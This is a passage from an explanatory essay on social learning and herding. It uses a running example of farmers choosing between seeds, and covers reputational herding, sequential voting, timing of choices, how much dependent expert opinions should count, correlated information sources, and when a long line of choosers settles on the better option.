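Their next example separates the two motives. Suppose one plot in five fails and shows nothing, for able managers and others alike, and Ann sows H after an h and half the time after a failed plot. Her H is now slightly weaker evidence than Bob's l, which leaves him 54 per cent confident in L. An owner in Bob's position would sow L, but a manager sows H, even though his result is independent of Ann's. If employers expected him to sow L only after an l, a wrong L would prove that his plot had misled him and lower his reputation to 25 per cent. A wrong H would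 lower it only to 36 per cent, because it might have come from a failed plot, which is no sign of low ability. With these plots, Bob copies Ann whatever his own plot shows, as long as fewer than about a third of plots fail.

Correlated results can make Bob ignore even what he knows for certain. As an earlier section showed, if arbitrarily strong signals are possible, someone who wants the better seed always goes against Ann after some of them. Ottaviani and Sørensen built an example with conclusive signals in which a manager follows her anyway. Suppose able managers get conclusive proof 20 per cent of the time and others 15 per cent, and two able managers still always see the same thing. Ann has sown H on inconclusive evidence, and Bob has proof that H is worse. If he sows L, his reputation falls to 41 per cent, because he and Ann can't both be able. If he sows H and fails along with her,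 it is 51 per cent, so he sows H even though he knows it will fail.

The copying stops if managers know enough about their own ability. Suppose some managers, called promising, have private reasons to think well of themselves. With the plots in the table, Bob copies Ann until a promising manager is at least two-thirds likely to be able, or 56 per cent likely if results are independent. Above these levels, a promising Bob follows his own plot to set himself apart. Some unpromising managers then also go against Ann, on evidence too weak to justify it, which Ottaviani and Sørensen call "antiherding". Carol should give less weight to an L that goes against Ann's choice, because some of those who sow it are only trying to look able.

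Concern for reputation can even help Carol. Suppose sowing H now gains 1.5 or loses 1, the odds are even, and results are independent. An owner would copy Ann's H after an l, since H is worth sowing at even odds. A manager is indifferent, so he may as well follow his plot. This depends on an exact balance, and a slight lean in the odds would upset it.

### Wanting to differ or to fit in

People often do worse when others make the same choice. A shopper doesn't want the longest queue, and a firm earns less in a market that others have entered. Heinsalu (2019), in *Herding driven by the desire to differ*, adds this effect to the standard model. A person earns 1 for choosing correctly and loses k times the share of predecessors who made the same choice.

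Bob has only one predecessor, so copying Ann costs him k. If he believes in H with probability μ after seeing her sow it, sowing H is worth μ − k and sowing L is worth 1 − μ. He therefore sows H if

odds of H > (1 + k) ÷ (1 − k)

With plots of precision 2/3, a contrary result leaves Bob at even odds, so any positive k makes him follow his own plot. After two favourable results the odds are 4 to 1, and he still sows H unless k is above 0.6. When k is between 0 and 0.6, his choice therefore reveals his signal completely and no tie rule is needed. Above 0.6 he sows L whatever his plot shows, and Carol learns nothing from his choice. The slightest wish to match Ann would instead make him copy her.

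The change is more gradual when signals vary in strength. The next table shows the unbounded plots again, with readings from 0 to 1, for the case where Ann has sown H.

| What Bob wants besides the better seed | He sows H if his reading is above | Ratio of his H | Ratio of his L |
|---|---|---|---|
| To match Ann, worth 0.2 to him | 2/11 | 1.4 | 1/10 |
| Nothing | 1/4 | 1.7 | 1/7 |
| To differ from Ann, worth 0.2 to him | 1/3 | 2 | 1/5 |
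| To differ from Ann, worth 0.5 to him | 1/2 | 3 | 1/3 |

The more Bob wants to differ, the more Carol learns when he agrees with Ann and the less she learns when he doesn't. In the bottom row, his dislike of copying exactly offsets what he learned from Ann's field, so Carol learns as much from his choice as if he had never seen the field.

Heinsalu's main finding is that a dislike of copying can make later people copy more. Suppose four plots in five have precision 0.7 and the rest have 0.8, and each farmer knows only her own plot's precision. If nobody minds copying, then when Ann sows H, Bob sows L only if his plot has precision 0.8 and its result favours L. His agreement therefore raises Carol's belief in H only from 72 to 75 per cent, and she would still sow L if she had such a result herself. With k at 0.2, Bob always follows his own plot, so his agreement raises her belief to 87 per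 cent. She then sows H whatever her own result, although she too dislikes copying. Her chance of being in a cascade rises from 0 to 60 per cent.

In Heinsalu's numerical example it rises from 0 to 98 per cent, but those numbers don't seem to work. Ann's choice is about 99 per cent reliable there and a weak signal is 75 per cent reliable, so Bob would copy her even when his weak signal disagreed, unless k were nearly three times the largest value allowed. The general argument still holds, as the farmers' case shows. According to Heinsalu, earlier models by Gaigl and by Eyster and colleagues found that moderate crowding costs reduce herding and improve learning in the long run, and that large ones make people alternate between the options. Heinsalu instead studied the first few people in line. By the same reasoning, a wish to conform can reduce herding, because Bob's agreement is then weaker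 evidence and a later person's own signal can outweigh it.

Market prices also discourage copying. Bikhchandani and Sharma describe a model by Avery and Zemsky in which an asset is worth 1 or −1 and its price always equals its expected value given the trades so far. At a signal precision of 2/3, the price rises from 0 to 1/3 after Ann buys. Bob then values the asset at 3/5 if his signal is good, so he buys, and at 0 if it is bad, so he doesn't. Because the price already reflects Ann's choice, Bob's decision depends only on his own signal. Copying can return if traders are unsure how well informed the others are as well as what the asset is worth, because a single price can't reflect both uncertainties.

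Pay can have the opposite effect. Bikhchandani and Sharma also report a model by Maug and Naik in which a risk-averse investor earns less the better a benchmark investor does. She moves her portfolio towards the benchmark investor's, partly because the benchmark investor's choices are informative and partly because matching them reduces the risk to her pay. Her agreement with the benchmark is therefore weak evidence of what she privately knows, as in the top row of the table.

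### Voting on a shared decision

Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol vote in turn on which of Banerjee's two restaurants to eat at together, and the majority wins. As before, everyone starts out 51 per cent confident in A, and each has a signal of precision 2/3. Ann votes for A, and Bob's signal favours B. If he were eating alone, he would copy her. But if he votes for A here, A wins and the group is right 51 per cent of the time. If he votes for B, Carol decides, and if she follows her signal, the group is right 67 per cent of the time. So Bob votes according to his signal, and Carol can infer it from his vote.

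The reasoning also works for larger groups. Suppose nine people vote and the first four have all chosen A. The fifth has a signal for B. If she were choosing for herself, she would copy. But in a vote, A will win even if she votes for B, unless the last four all vote for B too. If they do, the other eight votes are split evenly, and her signal should decide. Her vote for B therefore changes the outcome only when B is the better bet.

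Dekel and Piccione (2000), in *Sequential Voting Procedures in Symmetric Binary Elections*, proved this in general. If equally well-informed voters choosing between two options at the same time all use their signals in the same way, and none could do better by changing only her own vote, then the same is true when they vote one after another, in any order. This is because a voter should always vote as though hers were the deciding vote, and she learns nothing more about that situation from seeing the earlier votes. The result fails if some voters have better signals, since it then matters who voted for what.

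The voting rule affects how much a vote reveals. If H needs all three votes and the starting odds are even, a voter's choice matters only when the other two vote for H. If the other two always followed their signals, a voter with an l should still vote for H, because two of the three signals would favour it. In the stable pattern, each voter with an l votes for H about a third of the time, so Bob's vote for H has a ratio of 1.4 instead of 2. Dekel and Piccione showed that under unanimity the order of voting makes essentially no difference to how people vote.

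Voters may also settle into copying. In *Herding with Collective Preferences*, Ali and Kartik (2011) studied people who all want one another to make the right choice, as voters, donors or farmers who share risks might. They found that behavior is also stable when each person chooses as if she cared only about her own choice being right. With even odds and equally precise signals, a cascade then starts as soon as one option leads by two votes. In the restaurant example, Bob copies Ann's vote for A. Voting B would not help, because Carol, expecting him to copy, would ignore his vote and follow Ann whatever her own signal.

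Bob's vote can reveal his signal or hide it in the same election, depending on what he expects Carol to do. The three friends choose the right option 74 per cent of the time if everyone votes their signal, and 71 per cent if each votes as though eating alone. Ali and Kartik give reasons to take the second, less accurate pattern seriously. People can follow it without thinking about when their vote would decide the result, and if others follow it, even a slight wish to have personally voted for the right option makes it strictly best. A voter who also wants later voters to choose well has another reason to follow her signal.

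The two papers differ on American presidential primaries, where states vote in sequence and later ones tend to follow earlier ones. In 1992, Bikhchandani and colleagues interpreted this as an information cascade. Dekel and Piccione doubt it, and point out that a run of identical late votes doesn't necessarily show a cascade. In some stable patterns, early voters use their signals and later ones always vote for a particular option, with the same result as a simultaneous vote. Ali and Kartik think voters may well take cues from earlier states, as their model allows.

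### Choosing when to move

A fixed order of choices suits a queue or a roll call, but most people who can invest today can also invest next year. If Bob can wait, Carol has to interpret his delay as well as his choice.

Wang's *Dynamic Equilibrium Bunching* (2011) describes Zhang's 1997 model, in which people whose signals differ in precision choose when to act. The best-informed person invests first, and the others then invest in a rush that becomes a cascade. The farmers' example can show why. As before, sowing H gains 1 or loses 1.5, and sowing L gains or loses nothing. A gain that comes a year later is worth a tenth less. One farmer's plot has precision 0.8, the other's has 0.7, and both plots show h.

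The better-informed farmer expects to gain 0.5 by sowing H now. Waiting can't help her, because she would still sow H even if the other's plot had shown l. The less well-informed farmer expects to gain 0.25 if he sows now, and 0.42 if he waits and sows H only if she does. So she goes first, and he then copies her whatever his plot shows, as he would in a fixed order. The farmers therefore choose the order in which his result stays hidden.

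If the farmers don't know how precise each other's plots are, they can learn from each other's waiting. Farmers with a good result from a precise plot lose the most by waiting, so each season in which nobody sows H makes it less likely that anyone has had such a result.

When two farmers are equally well informed, each would like the other to go first. Chamley and Gale studied this problem in 1994 with a model in which an unknown number of people have the chance to invest, and an investment is worth more when more people have that chance. According to Wang, they concentrated on the case where everyone behaves alike and leaves the timing partly to chance. Suppose both plots have precision 2/3. A farmer with an h expects to gain 1/6 by sowing H now. If the other were certain to sow H after an h, she would do better to wait, because her expected gain would be 1/4. But they can't both wait for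 each other, so in equilibrium each farmer with an h sows H at once with probability 2/3. Waiting is then also worth 1/6, so the loss from delay equals the value of what she might learn.

If Bob sows nothing in the first season, his plot may have shown l, or he may now have an h and be waiting for Ann. His delay has a likelihood ratio of 5/7, so it is weaker evidence against H than an l, which has a ratio of 1/2. But if Ann has an h and has also waited, his delay still lowers her odds to 1.43, below the 1.5 she needs to sow H. About one time in sixteen, both farmers have good results and neither ever sows H. If Ann does sow H in the first season and Bob waits, his choice in the second season reveals his result, because he then sows H only if his plot showed h.

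Wang studied what happens if people settle into different roles instead. Ann sows H at once if her plot shows h, and Bob waits whatever his plot shows. Ann still expects to gain 1/6 after an h and Bob now expects 1/4, so neither is worse off than when they left it to chance. If Ann waits, Bob can be certain that her plot showed l, but Ann learns nothing from Bob's waiting because he would have waited anyway.

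Wang found that in larger groups a few people, whom he calls a bunch, decide in the first period while everyone else waits. If most of the bunch invest, everyone else follows in the next period. If most don't, nobody else ever invests, and if the numbers are close, another bunch forms. Five investors out of a thousand is very good news if the bunch had five members, because all of them invested. In the extreme case where people lose nothing by waiting, one possible pattern is a bunch of one in every period, which is the fixed order that the 1992 models assumed.

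The freedom to wait can also weaken the protection against herding that a richer set of options gives. Chari and Kehoe (2002) argue in *On the Robustness of Herds* that herds survive even when people can choose how much to invest, if they can also choose when. Waiting may be part of the reason, since a person who invests nothing for now doesn't reveal how strong their doubts are.

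## How much a second agreeing voice should count

People who can't judge a question for themselves often go by how many others hold each view. A patient feels surer about an operation when two doctors recommend it, and may never ask whether the second doctor did more than read the first one's notes. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, studies a layperson who must choose between two experts who disagree. The layperson can't judge the question herself, but she can see which side more of the other experts take.

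Goldman doubts that she should simply side with the larger group. A guru may have followers who believe whatever he believes, or she may hear a rumour from four people who all accepted it uncritically. In either case, the extra voices shouldn't make her more confident. Yet in a 1981 model by Lehrer and Wagner, anyone whose opinion is better than a random guess gets some weight. A follower who always agrees with a reliable guru is right exactly as often as the guru, so he would get weight too. The guru could then make his own view more persuasive just by recruiting more followers.

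### Goldman's test

Goldman applies Bayes' rule to the layperson's odds of a claim H. When she learns that experts X and Y both believe it, she needs the likelihood ratio for the pair. The probability that both believe H is the probability that X does, times the probability that Y does given that X does. The ratio for the pair is therefore a product of two ratios:

[P(X believes H, if H is true) ÷ P(X believes H, if H is false)] × [P(Y believes H given that X does, if H is true) ÷ P(Y believes H given that X does, if H is false)]

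The first bracket is the evidence she already had from X alone, so Y can add evidence only through the second. If Y follows X blindly, Y is certain to believe H once X does, whether or not H is true. The second bracket is then 1 ÷ 1, so X and Y together give her exactly as much evidence as X alone.

The same happens with a follower who agrees with X only some of the time, whether in 80 per cent of cases or 40. If he is as likely to agree when X is wrong as when X is right, the two probabilities cancel. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". Y's agreement should raise the layperson's confidence only if Y is more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong.

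The second bracket is the ratio Carol needs for Bob's choice, given Ann's choice. It is also 1 if Bob usually copies Ann but now and then sows the other seed on a whim.

Goldman describes two ways Y could pass the test. Y may have reached his belief without X, as a separate eyewitness or through his own experiment. Or he may have listened to X's reasons, looked for flaws X had not considered, and agreed only after ruling them out. Either way, he might have noticed if X had been wrong. The layperson needs some reason to think one of these things happened. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that she may assume independence until she has evidence against it. That assumption might be reasonable for strangers, but if Carol knows that Bob could see Ann's field, she already has such evidence.

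When experts are divided, a small group can outweigh a large one if its members are more reliable and depend less on one another. Goldman says he would not tell a novice to side with creationists even if they outnumbered evolutionary scientists, partly because he thinks creationists depend more on their opinion leaders.

### Followers who choose whom to follow

Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, argues that dependent opinions can sometimes add something, and that Goldman's formal argument relies on an illegitimate assumption. Alves and Posselt explain the objection in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, a Portuguese-language review of the debate. Goldman treats the probabilities in his formula as constant, but they measure how far it is rational to believe something on given evidence, so they change as the layperson learns more. Suppose several sensible people accept whatever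 a certain weather forecaster says because they know her record. They may judge forecasters well even if they forecast badly themselves, so someone who doesn't know her record should trust her forecast more on learning that they believe it.

The farmers example shows how much such a follower's choice should count. As in an earlier example, Ann's plot is equally likely to have precision 0.9 or to be worthless. Bob knows which, but Carol doesn't. Bob has no plot of his own, so he sows what Ann sows if her plot is good and tosses a coin if it is worthless. If Carol sees only that Ann sows H, she should be 70 per cent confident in H. If Bob sows H too, she should be 77 per cent confident, although he has no evidence of his own about the seeds. If he sows L, her confidence should fall to 50 per cent, because he goes against Ann only when her plot is worthless.

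Goldman's formula gives the same answer if the probabilities in it are Carol's. Once Ann has sown H, Carol thinks Bob is 82 per cent likely to sow it if H is better and 58 per cent likely if it isn't, so his choice has a likelihood ratio of 1.41 and he passes the test. Coady's followers therefore don't refute the formula, but they show that Carol can't conclude "Bob adds nothing" from "Bob follows Ann" unless she already knows as much as he does about how good Ann is. If she knew that Ann's plot was good, she would be 90 per cent confident with or without Bob. No number of such followers can take her above 90 per cent, because they can only tell her that Ann is worth following.

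### Copying in an exam

The philosopher Jennifer Lackey argued in 2013 that we don't need a special principle for dependent opinions. Barnett, in *Belief Dependence*, explains her argument with a logic exam. Anna gives one answer, and Beth gives the opposite one, which Chad takes from her. If Chad first checked Beth's working, or satisfied himself that she was good at logic, his agreement counts for something. If he merely parroted her, it counts for nothing, but then he was reasoning badly and isn't Beth's equal. Lackey thinks this explains why parroted agreement doesn't count, without any appeal to dependence. Alves and Posselt also report her point about partial dependence. If two experts both rely on the same new book but also bring their own expertise to it, a novice who hears both has more reason to believe them than if she had heard only one.

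Barnett replies that someone who always repeats another person's answers is exactly as accurate as that person. Anyone who measures experts by accuracy must therefore still appeal to dependence to explain why the second answer is worthless. He proposes that the second opinion adds nothing if an onlooker who knew the first could have predicted it with certainty. Suppose Chad copies only people he has judged reliable, and he gives the same answer as Beth. If the onlooker doesn't yet know what Chad thinks of Beth, his agreement is new evidence because it shows that he judged her reliable. If the onlooker already knows that he approves of Beth, his answer adds nothing.

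The table applies Goldman's ratio to Barnett's students. The questions have two possible answers, and Beth is right five times in six.

| How Chad answers | Agrees with Beth when she is right | Agrees with her when she is wrong | Ratio of his agreement | Confidence in their shared answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies her | 1 | 1 | 1 | 83% |
| Rolls a die, and contradicts her on a six | 5/6 | 5/6 | 1 | 83% |
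| Copies her, but finds and corrects half her mistakes | 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 91% |
| Works alone and is as good as she is | 5/6 | 1/6 | 5 | 96% |
| Is as good as she is, but never wrong when she is | 4/5 | 0 | No limit | 100% |

When Chad rolls a die, his answer is worthless as evidence, even though nobody can predict it with certainty. Barnett handles this case by treating the answer as a mixture of Beth's opinion, which the onlooker already knows, and the die, which is irrelevant. Goldman's ratio gives the same result directly, so it seems the better test.

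In the bottom row, agreement counts for more than it would from someone who worked alone. Barnett thinks milder versions of this case are realistic, for example when two people have complementary skills and rarely make mistakes in the same area.

An onlooker who has heard several opinions has to hold all of them fixed when judging what another one adds. In another of Barnett's examples, Dawn asks three friends who work separately and adopts the majority answer. If each friend is right five times in six, Dawn is right 93 per cent of the time, more often than any one friend. Her answer is useful to someone who hasn't asked her friends, but it adds nothing for an onlooker who has already heard all three.

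### When both read the same source

Two people's judgments can be dependent even if neither saw what the other did, if they used the same method. Barnett imagines millions of people who tell a chicken's sex from its strut, a method that is right 90 per cent of the time and that nobody ever misapplies. If one of them judges a chicken to be male, an onlooker should be 90 per cent confident that it is, and she should be no more confident if all of them do. If Dawn then judges it to be female, using an equally reliable method based on head movements, the onlooker should think male and female equally likely, despite the millions who said male.

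In this case, everyone goes by their own observation, and each judgement reveals exactly what that person saw. The opening section showed that Bob's choice has a ratio other than 1 whenever it depends on his signal, but the algebra assumed that the two plots err independently. If Ann and Bob both rely on the same trial in the same seed catalogue, Bob can follow his own signal and Carol can infer it from his field, but she learns nothing she hadn't already learned from Ann's field.

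Most real sources overlap only in part. In *Social Learning with Correlated Information*, Awaya and Krishna (2026) give the example of investors who hear from different advisers and newsletters that all draw on the same official announcements and market rumours. In their model, there is a fixed probability, here called c, that a person has the same source as the person before her and so gets the same signal. Otherwise she gets a new, independent signal. The precision of each signal on its own does not depend on c.

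Suppose both signals have precision p, Ann's was h, and the farmers share a source with probability c. The chance that Bob's signal is also h is then p + c(1 − p) if H is better and (1 − p) + cp if L is better. At a precision of 2/3, the likelihood ratio of a second h is 2 when c is 0, 1.5 when c is 1/4, 1.25 when c is 1/2 and 1 when c is 1. The ratios are the same if Bob has an independent plot but follows Ann with probability c when it contradicts her. For Carol, a one-in-two chance that the farmers share a source therefore weakens Bob's agreement as much as if he tossed a coin at every tie.

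If Bob's signal contradicts Ann's, its ratio is 1/2 for any c below 1. Two people with the same source would have had the same signal, so a disagreement proves that their sources were separate. The possibility of a shared source therefore weakens the evidence from agreement but not from disagreement.

People can also take longer to start copying when they are likely to share a source. Suppose everyone starts out 55 per cent confident in H, the plots have precision 2/3, and the first farmers all sow L. If the plots are independent, two L fields are enough to make the third farmer sow L whatever her own plot shows. If neighbours share a source three times in four, each further L adds so little evidence that farmers keep following their own plots until there are four L fields.

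Awaya and Krishna show that if people's signals are correlated to some degree, any finite record of choices could come from people who reason correctly. Someone who sees ten others choose L and then chooses H may look irrational to an onlooker who assumes independent signals, but she may know that the ten had much the same information. Carol can't tell from the fields alone whether the farmers shared information, so she has to find out where they got it.

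### Who saw whom

Carol also has to know what Bob could see. Brown and Pevnitskaya (2024), in *Information Aggregation in Directed Networks*, study people who see only some of the earlier choices. When signals are equally precise and people follow their own signal at a tie, only someone who has seen at least two earlier choices might copy. So at a precision of 2/3, three H fields in a row give odds of 8 to 1 if the third farmer could see only one of the other two fields, and 4 to 1 if she could see both.

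Now suppose Carol doesn't know whether Bob saw Ann's field before he sowed. Ann's plot has precision 0.7 and Bob's has 0.6, so he copies her if he saw her field and otherwise follows his own plot. Carol thinks the two are equally likely. If both farmers sow H, her confidence in H should be 73 per cent. It would be 70 if she knew that Bob had seen Ann's field and 78 if she knew that he hadn't. The 73 is nearer to 70 because the match raises the chance that he saw her field from 50 to 65 per cent. If Ann sows H and Bob sows L, he can't have seen her field, and Carol's belief in H falls to 61 per cent.

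She gets the same three figures if each farmer could see any field already sown but she doesn't know who sowed first. If the less well-informed farmer sowed first, neither copied.

With more people, the less popular option can be more likely to be the better one if the order of choices is unknown. Cavatorta, Guarino and Huck, in *Social Learning with Partial and Aggregate Information*, mention a model by Callander and Hörner in which people see only how many have chosen each option, and some are better informed than others. In a small example, one farmer in four has a plot that always shows the better seed, and the other plots show nothing. Farmers without information sow whichever seed the fields favour and toss a coin if the fields favour neither. An onlooker sees two H fields and one L field but doesn't know the order in which they were sown.

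An uninformed farmer may have sown L first, before an informed one sowed H. Or an informed farmer may have sown L after one or two uninformed ones had sown H. The probability of this pattern is 27 in 256 if L is the better seed and 15 in 256 if H is. The onlooker should therefore be 64 per cent confident that L is better, even though it was sown in only one field.

People often can't see when others refuse. Cavatorta and colleagues point out that a doctor may know how many others have prescribed a new drug, but not how many considered it and stayed with the old one. In their model, people decide in random order whether to invest. Each sees how many have invested so far, but doesn't know how many have declined or where she is in the order.

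Suppose three people have signals of precision 0.7, and each can see earlier investments but not earlier refusals. By the theory, someone who sees no investments always follows her own signal. Seeing none is weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 0.63, because she may be the first to choose. If she could see that two people had declined, the ratio would be 0.18. One visible investment has a ratio of 1.56, compared with 2.33 for an investment known to be the first mover's, because someone else may have declined unseen. Two visible investments have a ratio of 5.4, because she must then be last and nobody can have declined.

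No one in this model should ever ignore a good signal and refuse. If everyone who saw no investments refused whatever her signal, no one would ever invest, and the lack of investments would give no information about the project. People can still copy an investment, but this takes longer than when refusals are visible, where a lead of two investments over refusals is enough. Here, a person with a bad signal should ignore it after four investments in a group of ten and after seven in a group of nineteen.

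### Counting every choice as a signal

Someone who ignores these complications will treat each choice as if it rested only on the chooser's private signal. The economists Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin analysed this mistake in papers of 2010 and 2014. Bob can't make the mistake, because he has seen only Ann's choice, which did rest only on her signal. The third person is the first who can make it, by counting Ann's signal once in her choice and again in Bob's.

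Suppose five farmers with unbounded plots state their confidence in H one after another, as they did for the seed merchant, each seeing all the earlier statements. The first two have readings of 2/3, which favour H by 2 to 1. The other three have readings of 1/3, which favour L by 2 to 1. From Carol onwards, each farmer treats every earlier statement as if it were a private reading and multiplies all the stated odds by her own.

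| Farmer | Own reading | States, if she counts every statement as a private reading | Would state, if she reasoned correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 2/3 | 67% | 67% |
| Bob | 2/3 | 80% | 80% |
| Carol | 1/3 | 80% | 67% |
| Dan | 1/3 | 94% | 50% |
| Fifth farmer | 1/3 | 99.6% | 33% |

The fifth farmer is almost certain of H, although three of the five readings favour L. Without realising it, she has counted Ann's reading eight times, Bob's four times, Carol's twice, and Dan's and her own once each. The earlier readings were counted repeatedly because farmers passed on what they had learned from others as though it were new.

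Cavatorta and colleagues describe a related model by Guarino and Jehiel, in which people reason only roughly about how others choose. People in this model also give too much weight to early signals, especially when they can see many predecessors, but not if they see only the person directly before them.

To avoid the mistake, Carol should use Bob's statement and ignore Ann's, because his already includes hers. If Bob and Dan had each seen Ann's statement but not each other's, Carol should multiply Bob's odds by Dan's and divide by Ann's, since both of them have counted her reading. So for given statements by Bob and Dan, the surer Ann was of H, the less sure Carol should be. Eyster and Rabin showed in 2014 that correct reasoning often requires moving away from some of the opinions one sees in this way.

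## What the group learns or loses

The farmers in Eyster and Rabin's example make mistakes because they misread one another. Even a long line of farmers who all reason correctly can settle on the worse seed, and how often this happens depends largely on how much Bob's choice reveals.

### Where the line ends up

Suppose again that all plots are equally precise, the odds start even, and each farmer sees every earlier field. Suppose also that anyone at a tie goes by her own plot, so that Ann and Bob both reveal their results. With probability p², both plots point to the better seed, and a cascade on that seed starts with Carol. With probability (1 − p)², both mislead, and the cascade is on the worse seed. Otherwise the two fields cancel, and Carol and Dan are where Ann and Bob began. Sooner or later a pair will match, so the line settles on the better seed with probability

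p² ÷ [p² + (1 − p)²]

If Bob flips a coin at a tie, he follows Ann half the time when their results differ. The chance that both sow the better seed is then p² + p(1 − p)/2, and the chance that both sow the worse one is (1 − p)² + p(1 − p)/2. The line settles on the better seed with probability

p(p + 1) ÷ [2(1 − p + p²)]

The table gives the chance that a long line ends up on the better seed.

| Precision of each plot | Ties go by one's own plot | Ties go by a coin flip | Ties go to the predecessor |
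|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 52% | 51.3% | 51% |
| 0.6 | 69% | 63% | 60% |
| 2/3 | 80% | 71% | 67% |
| 0.9 | 98.8% | 94% | 90% |

The figures for a precision of 2/3 match Carol's belief after two matching fields. Earlier pairs that differed cancel out, so whenever a cascade starts, the public belief is the same as it would be after two matching fields. It stays there, so the group never learns more than Carol knew when she stopped using her plot.

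Someone who saw a hundred plots that were each right two-thirds of the time, and went with the majority, would be right 99.97 per cent of the time. The line of farmers does much worse because, on average, only 3.6 of them sow according to their own plots. Everyone else copies, which is best for each of them but gives later farmers no new information.

The order of the results matters. If the first four plots show h, h, l, l, everyone sows H forever, but if they show l, l, h, h, everyone sows L forever. A farmer who saw all four plots directly would be at even odds in both cases.

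More precise plots help the line more than they help Ann. Raising the precision from 0.6 to 2/3 makes Ann right 7 percentage points more often and the line right 11 points more often, if people break ties by following their own plots. Bikhchandani and colleagues noted in 1992 that this fits research on innovations, which found that outsiders promoting new practices succeed more when they improve people's ability to judge those practices.

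A cascade is easy to break because it rests on little information. Suppose a thousand farmers have sown H, and an agricultural college then publishes a trial that shows l and is as precise as a single plot. The odds fall from 4 to 1 to 2 to 1, so the next farmer whose plot shows l is at a tie and sows L. If farmers flip coins at ties, the odds in a cascade are only 2.5 to 1, and a trial with a precision just above 0.56 is enough to break it. Bikhchandani and colleagues use this to explain how a small piece of public news can overturn a custom that almost everyone follows.

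### Whether Bob should see Ann's field

Two examples from Noguchi and colleagues show that stopping Bob from seeing what Ann did can help or hurt Carol, who sees both fields and has a plot of her own. It might help if copying would lose information.

In the first, every plot has precision 0.9 and anyone at a tie sows L. If Bob can't see Ann's field, Carol can infer both their plot results from their fields. She goes with the majority of those two results and her own, and is right with probability 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972.

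If Bob can see Ann's field, nothing changes when she sows H, because he still follows his own plot. When she sows L, he sows L too, since an h on his own plot would only bring him to a tie. Carol then can't infer his result from his choice, so she knows only Ann's and her own, and the same reasoning leads her to sow L. Across all cases, Carol is right with probability 0.981 if L is the better seed and 0.891 if H is, or 0.936 on average.

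This loss comes entirely from the tie rule. If Bob went by his own plot at a tie, Carol would be right with probability 0.972 either way. But hiding the first choice can also help when there are no ties. For the three experts of precision 0.7, 0.6 and 0.65 described earlier, hiding it would raise the chance of a right decision from 70 to 72 per cent, as much as changing the speaking order did.

In the second example, a plot can show a third result, written h*, which proves that H is better.

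| Result | Chance if H is better | Chance if L is better |
|---|---|---|
| l | 10% | 40% |
| h | 80% | 60% |
| h* | 10% | 0 |

Ann sows H after h or h*. If Bob can't see her field, he does the same, so when he sows H, Carol can't tell whether he had ordinary evidence (h) or proof (h*). If he sees that Ann has sown L, he sows H only after h*, because h isn't enough to outweigh her choice. If he does sow H, Carol knows he had proof.

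Carol is right with probability 0.766 if Bob can't see Ann's field and 0.7705 if he can. Her chance of being right differs between these cases only when H is better, Ann's plot showed l, Bob's showed h* and Carol's did not. This combination has probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009 if H is better, or 0.0045 overall.

The next table adds the bounded and unbounded plots from the section on signals of differing strength and shows what Bob can gain or lose.

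| Kind of plot | Carol right, Bob can't see Ann's field | Carol right, Bob can | Bob right, if he can't see it | Bob right, if he can |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision 0.9, ties go to L | 97.2% | 93.6% | 90% | 90% |
| Bounded (1/2 + s and 3/2 − s) | 68.4% | 67.8% | 62.5% | 65.6% |
| Unbounded (2s and 2 − 2s) | 85% | 85% | 75% | 81.3% |
| Rare proof of H | 76.6% | 77.05% | 65% | 73% |

Seeing Ann's field never hurts Bob, because he can ignore it. With the bounded plots, Bob gains about three points when he sees it, while Carol loses half a point. Hiding the field would make sense there only if many more people were going to learn from his choice. With the unbounded plots, Carol does equally well either way, because her gain when Bob disagrees with Ann makes up for her loss when he agrees.

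Noguchi and colleagues proved that no pattern of who sees whom among the earlier people is always best for the last person. If she sees them all, each pattern is better for her than every other under some combination of starting beliefs and signals.

### Guinea pigs

Hiding the early choices helps most when many people choose in turn. According to Noguchi and colleagues, Sgroi showed in 2002 that a group can learn more if some people, whom he called guinea pigs, choose without seeing anyone else's choice. Everyone after them sees all the earlier choices.

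Suppose each farmer's own plot points to the better seed two times in three, farmers follow their own plot when the evidence is tied, and the first ten can't see one another's fields. The line then settles on the better seed 90 per cent of the time, instead of 80 per cent when no fields are hidden. If the first twenty can't see one another's fields, this rises to 95 per cent. These early farmers must rely on their own plots, and most of them would have done better by looking at their neighbours' fields. Together, the first ten lose 0.86 of a good harvest on average. The next ten gain slightly more than that between them, and every later farmer adds to the group's net gain.

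The best number of guinea pigs depends on how often someone has very strong evidence. Noguchi and colleagues studied signals that have a small chance of being conclusive, in either direction, and otherwise have ordinary precision. Any chance that Ann had proof makes her choice slightly stronger evidence than an ordinary result pointing the other way, so Bob copies her unless he has proof himself, and no tie rule is needed.

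When ordinary signals have a precision of 2/3 and one signal in twenty is conclusive, Carol is right 77 per cent of the time if Bob can't see Ann's field and 71 per cent if he can. When one signal in four is conclusive, Carol does equally well either way. When one in two is conclusive, she is right 94 per cent of the time if he can't see the field and 96 per cent if he can, because Bob then often has proof and reveals it when he chooses differently from Ann.

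For longer lines, Noguchi and colleagues judge each arrangement by how often the last person is right. With the same ordinary precision, she does best if everyone sees all earlier choices when more than one signal in four is conclusive. When fewer than one in thirteen are, everyone before her should choose alone, however long the line, provided its length is odd. In between, the best number of people to have choose alone first stops growing once the line is long enough. Better ordinary signals raise both limits. At a precision of 0.9, they are 78 and 62 per cent, so hiding the early choices is best for the last person unless most signals are conclusive.

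### Signals with and without a ceiling

Carol can still learn something from Bob's choice when signal strength is bounded, but the bound affects whether a long line of people settles on the better option. Smith and Sørensen showed that with two states, if signals are unbounded, everyone from some point on chooses the better option. If signals are bounded, the line may stay on the worse one forever.

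Bikhchandani and colleagues give a short argument for the unbounded case. If the public belief settled short of certainty, a strong enough signal could still change the next person's choice, so every choice would remain about equally informative. An onlooker watching an endless series of such choices would become certain, which contradicts the assumption.

With the unbounded plots, the chance of being right is 85 per cent for Carol and climbs towards 100 for later farmers. With the bounded plots, it is 68 per cent for Carol and never passes 75 for anyone.

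In the bounded line, learning stalls even though nobody strictly copies. After one, two, three and four H fields, the odds of H are 1.67, 2.14, 2.46 and 2.66. Each further H field closes about three-eighths of the remaining gap to 3, the level at which no reading could outweigh the odds, so they never reach it. Even so, with probability one, everyone from some point on makes the same choice. Economists call this a limit cascade. One time in four, everyone ends up sowing the worse seed.

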